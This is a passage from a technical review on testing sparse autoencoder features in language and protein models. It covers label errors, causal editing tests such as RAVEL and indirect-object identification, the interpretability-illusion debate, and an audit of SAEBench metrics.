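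The comparison is a harsh test of whether the features are real, because an ordinary probe learns a direction for the chosen category, whereas the SAE's directions were fixed before anyone chose it. Kantamneni and colleagues acknowledge that even a dictionary of the model's true features might give a probe only a mild advantage. Their result is strong evidence against using these SAEs as classifiers when labels are available, but weaker evidence about whether individual features match human categories. That second inference also depends on how reliable probing is as a benchmark.

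### When the labels are wrong

Label errors lower the score of even a perfect feature, especially when the property is rare. Suppose 200 of 10,000 tokens have a property, a feature is on for exactly those 200, and annotators mislabel 1% of all tokens at random. They miss two of the 200 and wrongly label 98 others as having the property. The feature now appears to have 198 true positives, 2 false positives and 98 false negatives, so its F1 drops from 1 to 0.80. If half of all tokens had the property, the same error rate would reduce F1 only to 0.99.

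Kantamneni and colleagues found probable label errors in CoLA, a standard collection of sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical. One SAE feature that seemed to detect ungrammatical text often disagreed with the labels, and many of the sentences it picked out did look ungrammatical. They had three language models judge 1,000 of the sentences. The models' majority verdict differed from 25% of the labels, while native speakers in an earlier check had disagreed with 13%.

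On the disputed sentences, the single feature agreed with the language models more often than a probe on 128 SAE features, which in turn did better than an ordinary probe. This may be because a probe with many weights can learn the annotators' errors, whereas a single feature has almost nothing to adjust. But all three had about the same accuracy over the whole set of corrected labels, so the single feature must have done worse on the undisputed sentences. The corrected labels are also open to doubt, because CoLA's sentences come from linguistics publications, which often discuss borderline cases, and a vote among language models may not be more reliable on those than the linguists' judgments. Finding the errors also didn't require an SAE, since an ordinary probe's disagreements with the original labels pointed to the same problem.

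Correct labels can also mislead. In a dataset of human and AI-written texts, one feature separated the two classes with an AUC of 0.82, but it responded mainly to full stops and other punctuation. The AI texts usually ended with a full stop, while the human texts were more likely to end with a space. The AUC alone would have suggested that the feature detected AI writing.

### When the category is in dispute

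Some mismatches occur even when the labels are correct and the feature has no fault. In the GUM treebank, the tag for interjections covers "like", "well" and "God" when speakers use them to react or hesitate. The classifier on 498 features found 89% of the interjections, but only 36% of the tokens it labeled as interjections had that tag. Precision was 14% for the tag "X", which annotators use for words that fit nowhere else, and there is little reason to expect a language model to have a feature for such a category.

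Prepositions and subordinating conjunctions are harder to separate. The treebank tags "since" as a preposition in "since Monday" and as a conjunction in "since you left". Bondielli and colleagues found that the features for the two tags overlap, which fits the view of some grammarians that "since" is a preposition in both uses. Annotators read the whole sentence, but Llama processes text from left to right, so its features at "since" can't depend on whether "Monday" or "you left" comes next. Even a model that had learned the treebank's rules perfectly could only guess the tag at that token.

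When a feature doesn't match a human category, a useful way to tell which is at fault is to look for a different description that removes the errors. Kantamneni and colleagues studied a feature that detected sentences containing the phrase "living room" with an AUC of 0.99. When they translated the sentences into French, the AUC fell to 0.64, and the feature didn't activate on the French phrase at all. "The English phrase 'living room'" is as simple a description as "living rooms", and it fits much better. The feature was fine, but the tester's category was too broad, which the English dataset alone could not have revealed.

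The S feature that is off on "short" has no comparable description. Its exceptions are unrelated to letters and make sense only to someone who knows which other words have their own features in that dictionary. The probe also shows that the model had the missing information, so the fault in this case lies with the SAE.

The labels can also correct an automatic description. One feature identified places in Italy with an AUC of 0.989, but a language model given only examples of the feature's activity had described it as "names of researchers and scientific authors".

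### Protein features without a match

The problem is stricter in biology because a curated database records facts about molecules but is far from complete. A protein is a chain of amino acids, and a protein language model reads each amino acid as one token. In *InterPLM*, Simon and Zou (2024) trained SAEs with 10,240 features on each layer of ESM-2, a small protein language model. They compared the features with 433 concepts from Swiss-Prot, a reviewed database that marks binding sites, structural motifs and domains (sections of a protein with their own structure or function).

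A feature counted as matching a concept if its F1 was above 0.5 on both halves of a sample of 50,000 proteins. Up to 2,548 features in a layer passed, and up to 143 concepts had a match. At most 46 of the model's own neurons per layer passed, matching 15 concepts. When the researchers shuffled the model's weights and trained new SAEs, no feature matched a biological concept, though hundreds matched individual amino acids.

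These numbers depend on an unusual definition of recall. One feature is active at only two positions in each tyrosine recombinase domain, which is hundreds of amino acids long. Its precision is perfect, but it detects only 1.1% of the amino acids in these domains, so its ordinary F1 is 0.02. Simon and Zou instead count a whole domain as detected if the feature is active at any position in it, which raises the feature's recall and F1 to 1.0. This is reasonable for finding which kind of domain a feature relates to, but it doesn't show that the feature represents the domain. A more accurate label for this feature would be "two conserved positions in tyrosine recombinases".

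Simon and Zou report that fewer than 20% of features across the layers matched a Swiss-Prot concept. Two later studies give very different figures. Setlur, Mihajlovic and Lee (2026), in *Interpreting Latent Protein Language Model Features with Geometric Annotations*, trained new SAEs on the same small model. They compared the features with InterPro, a larger database, and then with the local shape of the protein's backbone, short sequence patterns and position in the chain. *RumiFold* (2026) trained SAEs on a language model that had learned to fold proteins.

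| Study | Compared with | What counts as a match | Features matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simon and Zou | 433 Swiss-Prot concepts | F1 above 0.5 | under 20% |
| *RumiFold* | 9,276 Swiss-Prot concepts | Better prediction than an untrained dictionary's | 13.7% |
| Setlur and colleagues | InterPro labels for each amino acid | Significantly better than shuffled activity | 42–68% |
| Setlur and colleagues | InterPro, shape, patterns and position | Significantly better than shuffled activity | 87–95% |

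The last two rows concern the same features, so whether a feature counts as "unmatched" depends partly on the catalogue. It also depends on the criterion, and statistical significance is a weak one. A typical feature is active on about 1% of a protein's amino acids, so random guesses score about 0.01 on the measure used for shape, where 1 is perfect. A prediction that reliably scored 0.03 would be significant but nearly useless. Setlur and colleagues note that significance does not measure predictive strength.

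A higher share of matched features doesn't necessarily mean a better dictionary either. In *RumiFold*, 21.3% of features were labelled in an SAE trained on the model's input, compared with 13.7% in one trained on its internal memory after training on protein functions. But most of the extra labelled features detected protein families. Of 69 kinds of active site, where an enzyme's chemical reaction happens, 7 had their own feature in the first SAE and 19 in the second.

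An unmatched feature may therefore represent something well known that the catalogue omits. Simon and Zou describe a feature for a particular helix-shaped structure that occurs in many unrelated proteins but has no label in Swiss-Prot. Bau and colleagues had warned of the same limit for images. Catalogues of protein motifs are especially short. *MotifAE Reveals Functional Sequence Patterns from Protein Language Model* notes that the main database of short linear motifs had only about 350 entries in 2025.

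An unmatched feature might also reflect biology that nobody has discovered. *From Mechanistic Interpretability to Mechanistic Biology* (Adams, Bai and colleagues, 2025) uses SAE features to generate hypotheses about biological mechanisms. But an unmatched feature could just as well be an artefact of the SAE, such as a mixture of two unrelated patterns, and the lack of a match doesn't help to tell which it is. Descriptions written by a language model don't settle the question either. In *Interpretable enzyme function prediction via sparse autoencoder features of ESMC* (2026), GPT-5 wrote detailed biological descriptions for all 16,384 features of an SAE, whether or not they corresponded to anything real.

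More convincing evidence comes from predictions that someone can check elsewhere. One of Simon and Zou's features marks a conserved position in a motif called the Nudix box. Only one of the proteins that strongly activated it had no Nudix label in Swiss-Prot, but InterPro lists a Nudix motif for that protein, so the apparent false positive was probably an error in Swiss-Prot. Simon and Zou use another feature to propose where certain bacterial enzymes bind a sugar compound, in proteins for which the database lists no binding sites. They say these sites still need validation. A laboratory could test them by changing the amino acids in question and measuring whether the enzyme still binds the sugar.

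## Whether the model uses the feature: causal tests against known variables

A feature can match a known variable closely and still make no difference to the model's output, as with the adjective feature that Menon and colleagues found. To show that a model uses a feature, a tester has to change it and check that the output changes as it should.

### Ablation, patching and the counterfactual test

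The simplest edit is ablation, which removes a feature's contribution. If an SAE feature has strength $f_i$ and direction $d_i$, the tester subtracts $f_i d_i$ from the activation and runs the rest of the model as usual.

Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, distinguish what activates a feature from what the feature does. The two can differ because the encoder reads from the activation and the decoder writes to it. A label based on a feature's strongest examples describes only what activates it. In the early layers of Llama-3.1-8B, many encoders respond to a recognisable group of input tokens, but hardly any decoders promote a recognisable group of output tokens. In the late layers, the pattern reverses.

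The researchers then ablated features whose decoders promote a group of related tokens. In 88–100% of cases, depending on the model and layer, this changed the score of the feature's main token more than ablating another feature of matched size active at the same position. The size of the edit alone therefore doesn't explain the effect. But the researchers had picked these features because their decoders promote those tokens, so an effect on the tokens is not very surprising.

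Ablation also tests only a vague prediction. If removing a knight-on-f3 feature makes knight moves less likely, the edit may have removed the model's information about the knight's position, or it may have damaged the model's play in general. If nothing changes, other features may carry the same information.

Activation patching replaces the feature's value with its value on a different input, instead of setting it to zero. If the variable is known, the tester can run a counterfactual test by changing the variable inside the activation, working out the correct new output from the known rules, and comparing it with the model's output. The board edits in Othello-GPT passed this kind of test.

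Even a successful counterfactual test supports only a limited claim. *Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a model that refuses harmful requests. If replacing an activation changes how often the model refuses, the activation can affect refusal on the tested prompts. The result doesn't show that the edit works through the mechanism that normally produces refusals.

### Changing a city's country but not its language

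*RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) builds a counterfactual test from facts that a natural model has learned. The test covers cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations, each with at least four attributes. For example, each of the 3,552 cities has a country, language, continent, time zone, latitude and longitude.

To test a "continent" feature, the tester runs the model on "Paris is in the continent of" but gives the feature the value it has in "Tokyo is a large city". The model should now answer "Asia". The tester then makes the same edit on "People in Paris speak", where the answer should still be "French". *Cause* is the share of prompts about the chosen attribute on which the answer changes to the second city's value. *Iso* is the share of prompts about other attributes on which the answer stays correct for the first city. The final score is their average:

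$$\text{Disentangle} = \tfrac{1}{2}(\text{Cause} + \text{Iso}).$$

An edit that did nothing would score about 50% if the model answered every prompt correctly beforehand, because Cause would be near zero and Iso near 100%. An edit that turned Paris into Tokyo in every respect would also score about 50%, because Cause would be near 100% and Iso near zero.

The supervised methods in the comparison include distributed alignment search (DAS), which uses gradient descent to find directions that produce the intended change when patched. Its multi-task version, MDAS, also trains on the answers that should stay the same. On the language model Llama2-7B, the scores were:

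| Edit | Information used to choose it | New entities | New prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole activation | None | 40.5% | 39.5% |
| SAE features | Attribute labels | 48.6% | 46.8% |
| DAS | Intended changes | 56.5% | 57.3% |
| MDAS | Intended changes and answers to preserve | 60.1% | 65.6% |

By the 50% yardstick, the SAE edits were no better than leaving the model unedited. But the comparison is somewhat unfair to the SAE. DAS and MDAS were trained on the kind of edit the benchmark scores, whereas the SAE's features came from a linear classifier that only had to recognise the attribute. Huang and colleagues also replaced the activation with the SAE's reconstruction, so reconstruction errors could damage the answers.

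Chaudhary and Geiger (2024), in *Evaluating Open-Source Sparse Autoencoders on Disentangling Factual Knowledge in GPT-2 Small*, addressed the problem of poor feature selection. They trained a mask to select the features that best changed a city's country without changing its continent, or the reverse. Four public SAEs still struggled to match the model's own neurons, and none came close to DAS. RAVEL's scores are noisy, so small gaps between methods mean little, but the gap between the SAEs and DAS was large. Poor feature selection is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation for the SAEs' weak results.

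Some attributes are hard for any method to separate. None of the five supervised methods separated country from language or latitude from longitude, although language and continent could be separated. With DAS, editing the continent also changed the time zone 62% of the time.

A method that fails to separate two attributes isn't necessarily at fault. If a model works out a city's language from its country, changing Paris's country to Japan should also change its language to Japanese. RAVEL counts this as an error because it requires each attribute to change alone. Paris's real country and language are known facts, but the right answer for a Paris in Japan depends on which other facts the tester holds fixed.

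### A reference dictionary made from labels

A low score on RAVEL could mean that no sparse dictionary would do better. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2025) addresses this possibility by building a good dictionary from labels and then comparing SAEs with it.

The task is indirect object identification. GPT-2 Small, an early language model, has to continue "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to" with "Mary". Earlier work had identified the attention heads involved. Some detect which name appears twice, and later ones copy the other name. Three variables therefore describe each prompt: the indirect object (Mary), the repeated subject (John), and which of the two names comes first.

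To find the vector for "the indirect object is Mary", the researchers averaged the activations over all prompts where this is true and subtracted the average over all prompts:

$$u_{\mathrm{IO}=\mathrm{Mary}} = \mathbb{E}[a \mid \mathrm{IO}=\mathrm{Mary}] - \mathbb{E}[a].$$

They did the same for every subject and for both orders. The dictionary rebuilds an activation by adding three of these vectors to the overall average. To change Mary to Anna, one subtracts Mary's vector and adds Anna's.

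The researchers applied three tests to this dictionary and then to SAEs.

The approximation test replaces the model's activations with the dictionary's reconstructions and measures how much of the model's preference for the correct name survives. The reverse test replaces each activation with the average activation plus the reconstruction error. If the dictionary has captured everything relevant, the error should not help the model choose a name.

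The control test edited one variable by removing and adding a small number of features, then compared the output with the result of patching in the true activation from a prompt with the changed name or order. The test used whichever features worked best for each prompt, so the SAE didn't need one feature per name. It also measured how much of the activation each edit replaced, because a dictionary with a separate feature for every combination of names and order could make any edit by swapping one feature, without separating the variables.

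**Interpretability.** They tried to describe each feature in terms of the three variables, including combinations such as "the indirect object is Mary and comes first", and scored each description with F1. They also checked whether the features with good descriptions were the ones that mattered for the output.

In the first version of their paper, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024) found that edits with the supervised dictionary agreed with the true patch more than 80% of the time. SAEs had many interpretable features but were less successful at control. The post *SAEs discover meaningful features in the IOI task* explains that the researchers had not optimised the SAEs much, and that SAEs came close to the supervised dictionary after a wider search. *Sparse Autoencoders Match Supervised Features for Model Steering on the IOI Task* (Makelov, 2024) reports that TopK SAEs almost matched it. The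 2025 version of the first paper therefore describes standard SAEs as markedly worse at control, but TopK and gated SAEs (gated SAEs decide separately whether a feature is active and how strongly) as competitive.

The successful SAEs had a considerable advantage because they were trained only on prompts from this task. The TopK version also used three active features per activation, the same number as the supervised dictionary. Standard SAEs trained on ordinary web text did much worse. In the 2024 experiments, a clear effect often required changing 32 or more of their features, which sometimes replaced almost the entire reconstruction. They did about as well as SAEs trained on the task whose feature directions were random and fixed during training. The results show that an SAE can find the right features when it is trained on little besides the task, which is not how people usually train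 SAEs for a language model.

The 2024 version also gives one reason an SAE may miss a variable the model uses. In one attention head, the subject and indirect-object names affect the output about equally, but the indirect-object vectors are slightly longer. Across a wide range of settings, SAEs learned features for many indirect objects but few subjects. When the researchers shortened the indirect-object vectors, more subject features appeared. Training rewards an SAE for reconstructing the large parts of an activation, whether or not they matter more to the model.

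### An edit that works through an unused pathway

A successful edit can also mislead. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, demonstrate this with a network that simply copies its input. It turns an input $x$ into three hidden numbers and combines them into an output $y$:

$$h = (x,\ 0,\ x), \qquad y = 0\,h_1 + 2\,h_2 + 1\,h_3 = x.$$

The value reaches the output through $h_3$. The first number also varies with the input but does not affect the output. The second would affect the output, but it is always zero.

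Suppose the tester runs the network on 1 and patches in values from a run on 5. The hidden numbers are $(1,0,1)$ in the first run and $(5,0,5)$ in the second.

| Direction patched | Hidden numbers after the edit | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| $h_1$ | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| $h_2$ | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| $h_3$ | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| Halfway between $h_1$ and $h_2$ | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

The last direction is $v = (1,1,0)/\sqrt{2}$. The two runs differ along it by $4/\sqrt{2}$, entirely because of $h_1$. Adding this difference back along $v$ raises both $h_1$ and $h_2$ by 2, and the increase in $h_2$ adds 4 to the output. The edit produces exactly the right answer, but it does so through $h_2$, which is always zero when the network runs normally.

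Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2 Small. They used DAS to look for a direction that represents which name comes first. One search covered the neurons of the eighth layer's MLP, a block that earlier work had found to contribute little to this task. The other covered the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output. The scores give the share of the model's preference for the correct name that each edit removed, so a score above 100% means that the model on average came to prefer the wrong name:

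| What the edit replaced | MLP neurons | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Only the part that later components read | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

The MLP has 3,072 neurons but writes only 768 numbers to the residual stream, so at least 2,304 independent directions in its neuron activations have no effect on its output. Most of the learned direction's effect depended on its component along these directions, as with $h_1$. Replacing all the neurons' activations slightly strengthened the correct answer, which makes it hard to argue that the MLP normally carries the name order. Makelov and colleagues even found an effective direction after replacing the MLP's weights with random ones. The residual-stream direction passed the same checks, although they could only approximate the part of it that later components read, using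 the three main heads that copy the name.

The same problem affects edits to facts. The researchers found directions that made a larger GPT-2 model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, but the effect disappeared when they removed the ignored part. They argue that this explains why a popular method for editing facts in a model's weights works even in layers where the fact doesn't seem to be stored.

### Is it an illusion?

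Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who include developers of DAS, reject the term in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They argue that such directions simply reflect how networks represent information.

Their main objection is that the test for an illusion also rejects $h_3$, the supposedly genuine direction. The output depends only on the direction $(0,2,1)$. The part of $h_3$ along it is $(0, 0.4, 0.2)$, and patching with this vector gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5.

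This calculation depends on leaving the shortened vector at its reduced length. A standard patch rescales the vector to length one, which brings the output back to 5. Rescaling therefore removes the loss here, whereas Wu and colleagues expect it to make the loss larger. The rescaled test also gives 5 for the halfway direction, so it doesn't support Makelov and colleagues either. Because the network has a single output, it reads only one direction, and the test always ends up patching that direction. The test is more informative in GPT-2, where the MLP's output has 768 dimensions.

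A better argument for the reply is that no direction in the small network is uniquely correct. In normal runs, $h_1$ and $h_3$ are always equal, so even the "genuine" edit produces a combination, $(1,0,5)$, that never occurs in them. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that rotating the coordinates would swap the genuine and illusory directions, but answer that in GPT-2 such a rotation would have to mix the MLP's neurons with the residual stream, which are separate parts of the model.

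Wu and colleagues also question the evidence from GPT-2, where the MLP edit changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases. They regard this as a failure to find anything. A preference score can fall by half without changing the answer, for example when the probability of the correct name drops from 0.505 to 0.5025. Makelov and colleagues reply that several components often share a signal, so a component that consistently removes half of the preference matters. For the factual edits, Wu and colleagues object that each direction trained on a single pair of facts, so it may have learned only to return the other answer. This objection doesn't apply to the experiment with names, which tested on new names and sentence templates.

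The MLP result shows that an edit can push the output in the intended direction without identifying where the model normally stores the variable, whether or not "illusion" is the right word for this. Such an edit may be enough for a tester who only wants to control the model, but it doesn't alone show that the model uses the feature.

### Controls, and what to do with the reconstruction error

Several controls follow from this example. The tester can patch the whole component to see whether it carries the variable at all, remove the part of the direction that doesn't affect later components, and check that the remaining part varies in ordinary runs. Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend using values that occur naturally, comparing the edit with others of the same size, and measuring effects on unrelated outputs.

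SAE edits need a further control because the reconstruction is never exact. Let $a$ be the activation, $\hat{a}$ its reconstruction, and $e = a - \hat{a}$ the error. If the tester changes the feature strengths from $f$ to $f'$ and passes on only the new reconstruction, the edit also deletes $e$. An error-preserving edit adds it back:

$$a' = W_{\mathrm{dec}} f' + b_{\mathrm{dec}} + e = a + W_{\mathrm{dec}}(f' - f).$$

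Suppose $a = (3,1)$ and the SAE reconstructs it as $(2,0)$, using one feature with direction $(1,0)$ and strength 2. The error is $(1,1)$. Switching the feature off gives $(0,0)$ if we drop the error and $(1,1)$ if we keep it. A null edit, which leaves the feature at 2, should not change the activation, but it does if we drop the error, giving $(2,0)$ instead of $(3,1)$. Keeping the error leaves the activation at $(3,1)$.

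Preserving the error can make an edit look weaker, because any information about a city's country that the SAE missed remains in $e$ and may still lead the model to the old answer. This weakness reflects a real limitation of the SAE, whereas damage from deleting $e$ would be little evidence about the feature. To measure how much relevant information the SAE has missed, Makelov and colleagues keep *only* the error and the average activation. Even an error-preserving edit can create an activation that never occurs naturally, so its effect may still come through a pathway the model doesn't normally use.

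### Models with a known mechanism

The evidence for GPT-2's normal mechanism comes from other experiments, which could also be wrong, so researchers have built transformers whose mechanism they chose.

Tracr, introduced by Lindner, Kramár and colleagues in 2023, compiles a short program into the weights of a transformer. One such program calculates what fraction of the tokens so far are "x". In the compiled model, the first layer marks each token with 1 if it is an "x" and 0 otherwise, and an attention head in the next layer averages these marks. After "x a x", the output is 2/3. Changing the mark on "a" from 0 to 1 should raise the output to 1. Because the tester knows where the mark is and which component reads it, a causal method that attributes the change to another component is demonstrably wrong.

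Compiled models are very unlike trained ones. Most of their weights are zero, and each variable has its own dimensions, so there is no superposition for an SAE to undo. A method that treats each dimension as a feature would do well on them but might fail on any language model. Lindner and colleagues also compressed some compiled models to make their variables overlap, but each still carries out only one small program.

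InterpBench, by Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), is a collection of somewhat more realistic models. Gradient descent sets their weights, but the training also requires each chosen component to play the role of a particular variable in a known program. Patching that component must change the output in the same way that changing the variable would, and patching a component outside the intended mechanism must leave the output unchanged. The collection includes models based on Tracr programs and one that performs a version of the indirect-object task.

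Researchers can use these models to test whether a method finds the right components and ignores the wrong ones. The models provide less evidence about methods that look for directions *inside* a component, because the training assigns roles to whole components. Patching a whole component with values from another input wouldn't expose an unused direction like $h_2$, so the training doesn't necessarily remove such directions. The training also suppresses every alternative route to the output, which removes the backup pathways that make ablation hard to interpret in natural models. A causal method that fails on Tracr or InterpBench probably has a serious fault, but one that succeeds has not yet been tested on superposition and redundancy together.

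## Checking the scores used on natural models

Natural models have no planted dictionary or compiled program to compare an SAE with, so researchers rank SAEs by proxy metrics. These measure things that a good dictionary should make possible, such as accurate reconstruction or features that people can describe. Researchers can check a proxy metric by applying it to synthetic activations, where they know how good each SAE really is. They can also apply it to SAEs or models with random parts, where there should be less to find.

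### SAEBench

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, collected eight metrics and applied them to more than 200 SAEs of seven designs:

| Metric | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Loss recovered | How well the model still predicts text when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the activation |
| Automated interpretability | How well a language model predicts a feature's activity from a written description |
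| Sparse probing | How accurately the best one, two or five features classify texts, for example by topic or language |
| RAVEL | Whether an edit changes one fact about a city or person and preserves the others |
| Absorption | How far other features take over from the main features for a word's first letter |
| Unlearning | Whether suppressing features removes knowledge of dangerous biology but not of other subjects |
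| Spurious correlation removal (SCR) | Whether switching off a few features removes a classifier's bias |
| Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) | Whether switching off the features for one class harms only that class's classifier |

SCR and TPP were new. For SCR, suppose that in a set of biographies every professor is a man and every nurse is a woman. A probe trained to tell the professions apart may rely partly on gender, and it will then do badly on biographies where the two are unrelated. The tester switches off the $N$ features most associated with gender and measures how much of the lost accuracy returns:

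$$\mathrm{SCR} = \frac{A_{\text{after}} - A_{\text{biased}}}{A_{\text{clean}} - A_{\text{biased}}},$$

where $A_{\text{clean}}$ is the accuracy of a probe trained on unbiased data. If the biased probe scores 0.60 before the edit and 0.75 after it, and the clean probe scores 0.90, SCR is 0.5.

For TPP, the tester trains one probe for each of several professions, then switches off the $N$ features that matter most to one probe. The score is the drop in that probe's accuracy minus the average drop for the other probes. For example, if accuracy drops by 0.20 for the "nurse" probe and by an average of 0.04 for the rest, the score is 0.16.

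Karvonen and colleagues found that accurate reconstruction did not reliably predict the other scores. Matryoshka SAEs reconstructed activations slightly worse than TopK and BatchTopK SAEs but did best on absorption, RAVEL, sparse probing, SCR and TPP. Larger dictionaries improved the loss-recovered and interpretability scores but worsened absorption and SCR in most designs. The best SAE therefore depends on which metrics one trusts, and Karvonen and colleagues argue against combining them into a single score because any weighting would be arbitrary.

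### Testing the metrics on planted features

Chanin, who also worked on SAEBench, audited six of its scores in May 2026. For one part of the audit, he trained 35 SAEs on SynthSAEBench, the synthetic benchmark with 16,384 planted features. The SAEs covered five designs at seven L0 levels, and each had 4,096 entries. He added an "oracle" whose directions are the first 4,096 planted features and whose encoder returns their exact strengths, so its MCC and F1 are both 1.

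The tasks imitate those in SAEBench. A sparse probe has to detect a planted feature, or a combination such as "feature 17 and feature 1,098". Four mutually exclusive sibling features replace four professions in TPP, and two features from different family trees replace profession and gender in SCR.

A good metric should rank the SAEs in roughly the order of their true quality. Chanin measured this with Spearman correlation, which is 1 if two rankings agree completely, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. He counted a metric as successful if it tracked either MCC, which scores directions, or F1, which scores activity:

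| Metric | Setting | Correlation with MCC | Correlation with F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing | 1 feature | 0.70 | 0.31 |
| Sparse probing | 16 features | 0.49 | −0.22 |
| SCR | 10 switched off | 0.65 | 0.41 |
| SCR | 500 switched off | −0.64 | −0.42 |
| TPP | 10 switched off | −0.03 | −0.69 |
| TPP | 500 switched off | 0.60 | −0.49 |

**Sparse probing** did fairly well. The rows above are for single planted features. With combinations of features, its correlation with MCC rose to between 0.82 and 0.87 when the probe used 16 SAE features. Sparse probing follows MCC more closely than F1, which is odd because a probe uses only the activity of features, not their directions. Chanin attributes this to the probe setting its own threshold for each feature, so that, unlike F1, it doesn't penalise a feature for being weakly active too often.

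The main weakness of sparse probing is saturation. With 16 features, almost every SAE detected single planted features with an accuracy above 0.99, although their MCC ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. The metric can identify a bad SAE but does not distinguish well between good ones.

**SCR** ranked the oracle below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs when ten features were switched off, the standard setting. With 500 switched off, better SAEs tended to get lower scores. Part of the reason may be that a perfect dictionary needs only one or two entries for the unwanted feature, so switching off ten also removes at least eight other features, some of which the probe may need. SAEBench presents results for 20 features, where SCR still correlated positively with MCC, so its published SCR comparisons fall outside the range where the ranking reverses.

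TPP showed no correlation with MCC at its standard setting and a strong negative correlation with F1. As a control, Chanin also ran it on planted features outside the first 4,096. The SAEs should mostly have no entries for these features, so the score should not depend on the SAE's quality. But it correlated with MCC more strongly on these features than on those inside the dictionary, at 0.42 with 10 features switched off and 0.71 with 500. Chanin suspects that TPP responds to how an SAE mixes features.

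### Do the results depend on the synthetic model?

To find out, Chanin repeated the tests on three variants of the synthetic model, with five newly trained SAEs for each. These are the correlations with MCC among the trained SAEs:

| Synthetic model | Sparse probing, 16 features | SCR, 10 switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Original (35 SAEs) | 0.49 | 0.65 |
| Strengths more variable | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Features half as common | 0.00 | 0.30 |
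| Features 1.5 times as common | 1.00 | −0.10 |

Chanin takes the range for SCR, from 0.90 to −0.10, as further evidence against the metric, and says that noise in the choice of tasks can't explain the range. This seems too strong, because if a metric ranked five SAEs at random, its correlation with MCC would have a standard deviation of 0.5. Sparse probing also varied just as widely, from 0.00 to 1.00, though Chanin attributes the zero to an irregular relation between MCC and L0 in that variant. The oracle's low rank is much better evidence against SCR.

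When the comparison included the oracle and three deliberately damaged SAEs, TPP's correlation with MCC was between 0.65 and 0.77 on the variants but only 0.18 on the original model. The damaged SAEs are easy to rank last, so the higher correlations don't show that TPP is reliable, but the lack of correlation may be specific to the original model.

A high sparse probing score doesn't guarantee that the dictionary has an entry for the probed concept. On two of the variants, the scores correlated with SAE quality even for planted features outside the first 4,096 (0.67 and 0.73). Chanin suggests that a probe can detect such a feature through others that tend to occur with it.

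Two of the six scores can't be tested this way, because automated interpretability needs real text and RAVEL needs a model whose answers can change. Chanin left out unlearning because it needs chat models, and absorption because it diagnoses one fault instead of measuring general quality.

### Noise, and scores that fall during training

Even a valid metric is of little use if its score changes every time someone runs it. Chanin ran each metric five times on the same public SAE for Gemma-2-2B, changing only the random seed. If the five scores have a standard deviation of $s$, then two SAEs scored once each must differ by about

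$$2.78 \times \sqrt{2}\, s \approx 3.93\, s$$

for the difference to be significant at the 5% level. The factor of $\sqrt{2}$ is there because both scores are noisy, and 2.78 is larger than the usual 1.96 because five runs give only a rough estimate of $s$.

| Metric | Average score | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|
| RAVEL | 0.706 | 0.004 |
| Sparse probing, 5 features, 113 datasets | 0.800 | 0.008 |
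| Automated interpretability | 0.839 | 0.016 |
| SCR, 10 switched off | 0.174 | 0.031 |
| Sparse probing, 1 feature, 5 datasets | 0.722 | 0.035 |
| TPP, 10 switched off | 0.025 | about 0.04 |

For TPP, the smallest reliable difference is larger than the score itself. The 113-dataset version of sparse probing, which SAEBench adopted from Kantamneni and colleagues, is much less noisy than the original five-dataset version. Chanin considers it the most reliable of the metrics he tested.

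Training adds another source of noise, because the same design gives a somewhat different SAE from each random start. Chanin trained four variants of the Matryoshka design three times each and compared them on 34 scores. Only seven scores differed between the variants by clearly more than the noise: four basic measures such as squared error, two versions of probing on the 113 datasets, and RAVEL. The variants differed in just one training setting, so they may be almost equally good, in which case the other scores should not separate them. But researchers often have to choose between SAEs that differ this little, and with a single run, the winner on most of these scores would depend largely on chance.

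Chanin also scored four SAEs repeatedly over a long training run. With 500 features switched off, SCR and TPP fell during training for all four. With 10 switched off, SCR still fell for the two BatchTopK SAEs, while TPP rose for all four.

He regards falling scores as a clear sign of a bad metric, since they suggest that an untrained SAE is better than a trained one. That assumes training improves an SAE in every respect. Training might instead spread concepts over more features, in which case SCR should fall. In the synthetic test, however, SCR with 500 features also produced a ranking opposite to the true one, so a fault in the metric is the more likely explanation.

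Chanin recommends that researchers stop using SCR and TPP. Without them, SAEBench's case for Matryoshka SAEs rests on absorption, RAVEL and sparse probing, which is still a reasonable basis. Its finding that larger dictionaries isolate concepts less well loses more support, because much of the evidence came from SCR.

### SAEs with random parts

Another check is to run the metrics on an SAE that is wrong by design. Chanin made two damaged versions of a public SAE for Gemma-2-2B. One kept the encoder but shuffled the directions among the features, so each feature was active at the same times as before but had another feature's direction. The other had random weights throughout and the same L0 as the original.

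| SAE | Sparse probing, 5 features | Automated interpretability | SCR | RAVEL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.858 | 0.790 | 0.208 | 0.697 |
| Shuffled directions | 0.857 | 0.790 | −0.002 | 0.290 |
| Random weights | 0.744 | 0.694 | −0.002 | 0.291 |

Sparse probing and automated interpretability depend only on when features are active, so they can't detect wrong directions. SCR can, despite its other faults. RAVEL scores fall well below 0.5, the score for an edit with no effect, probably because SAEBench's version doesn't add the reconstruction error back, so a bad reconstruction spoils the model's answers. Random weights score 0.744 on probing, so someone who compared that score only with the 0.5 expected from guessing might think the SAE had learned something.

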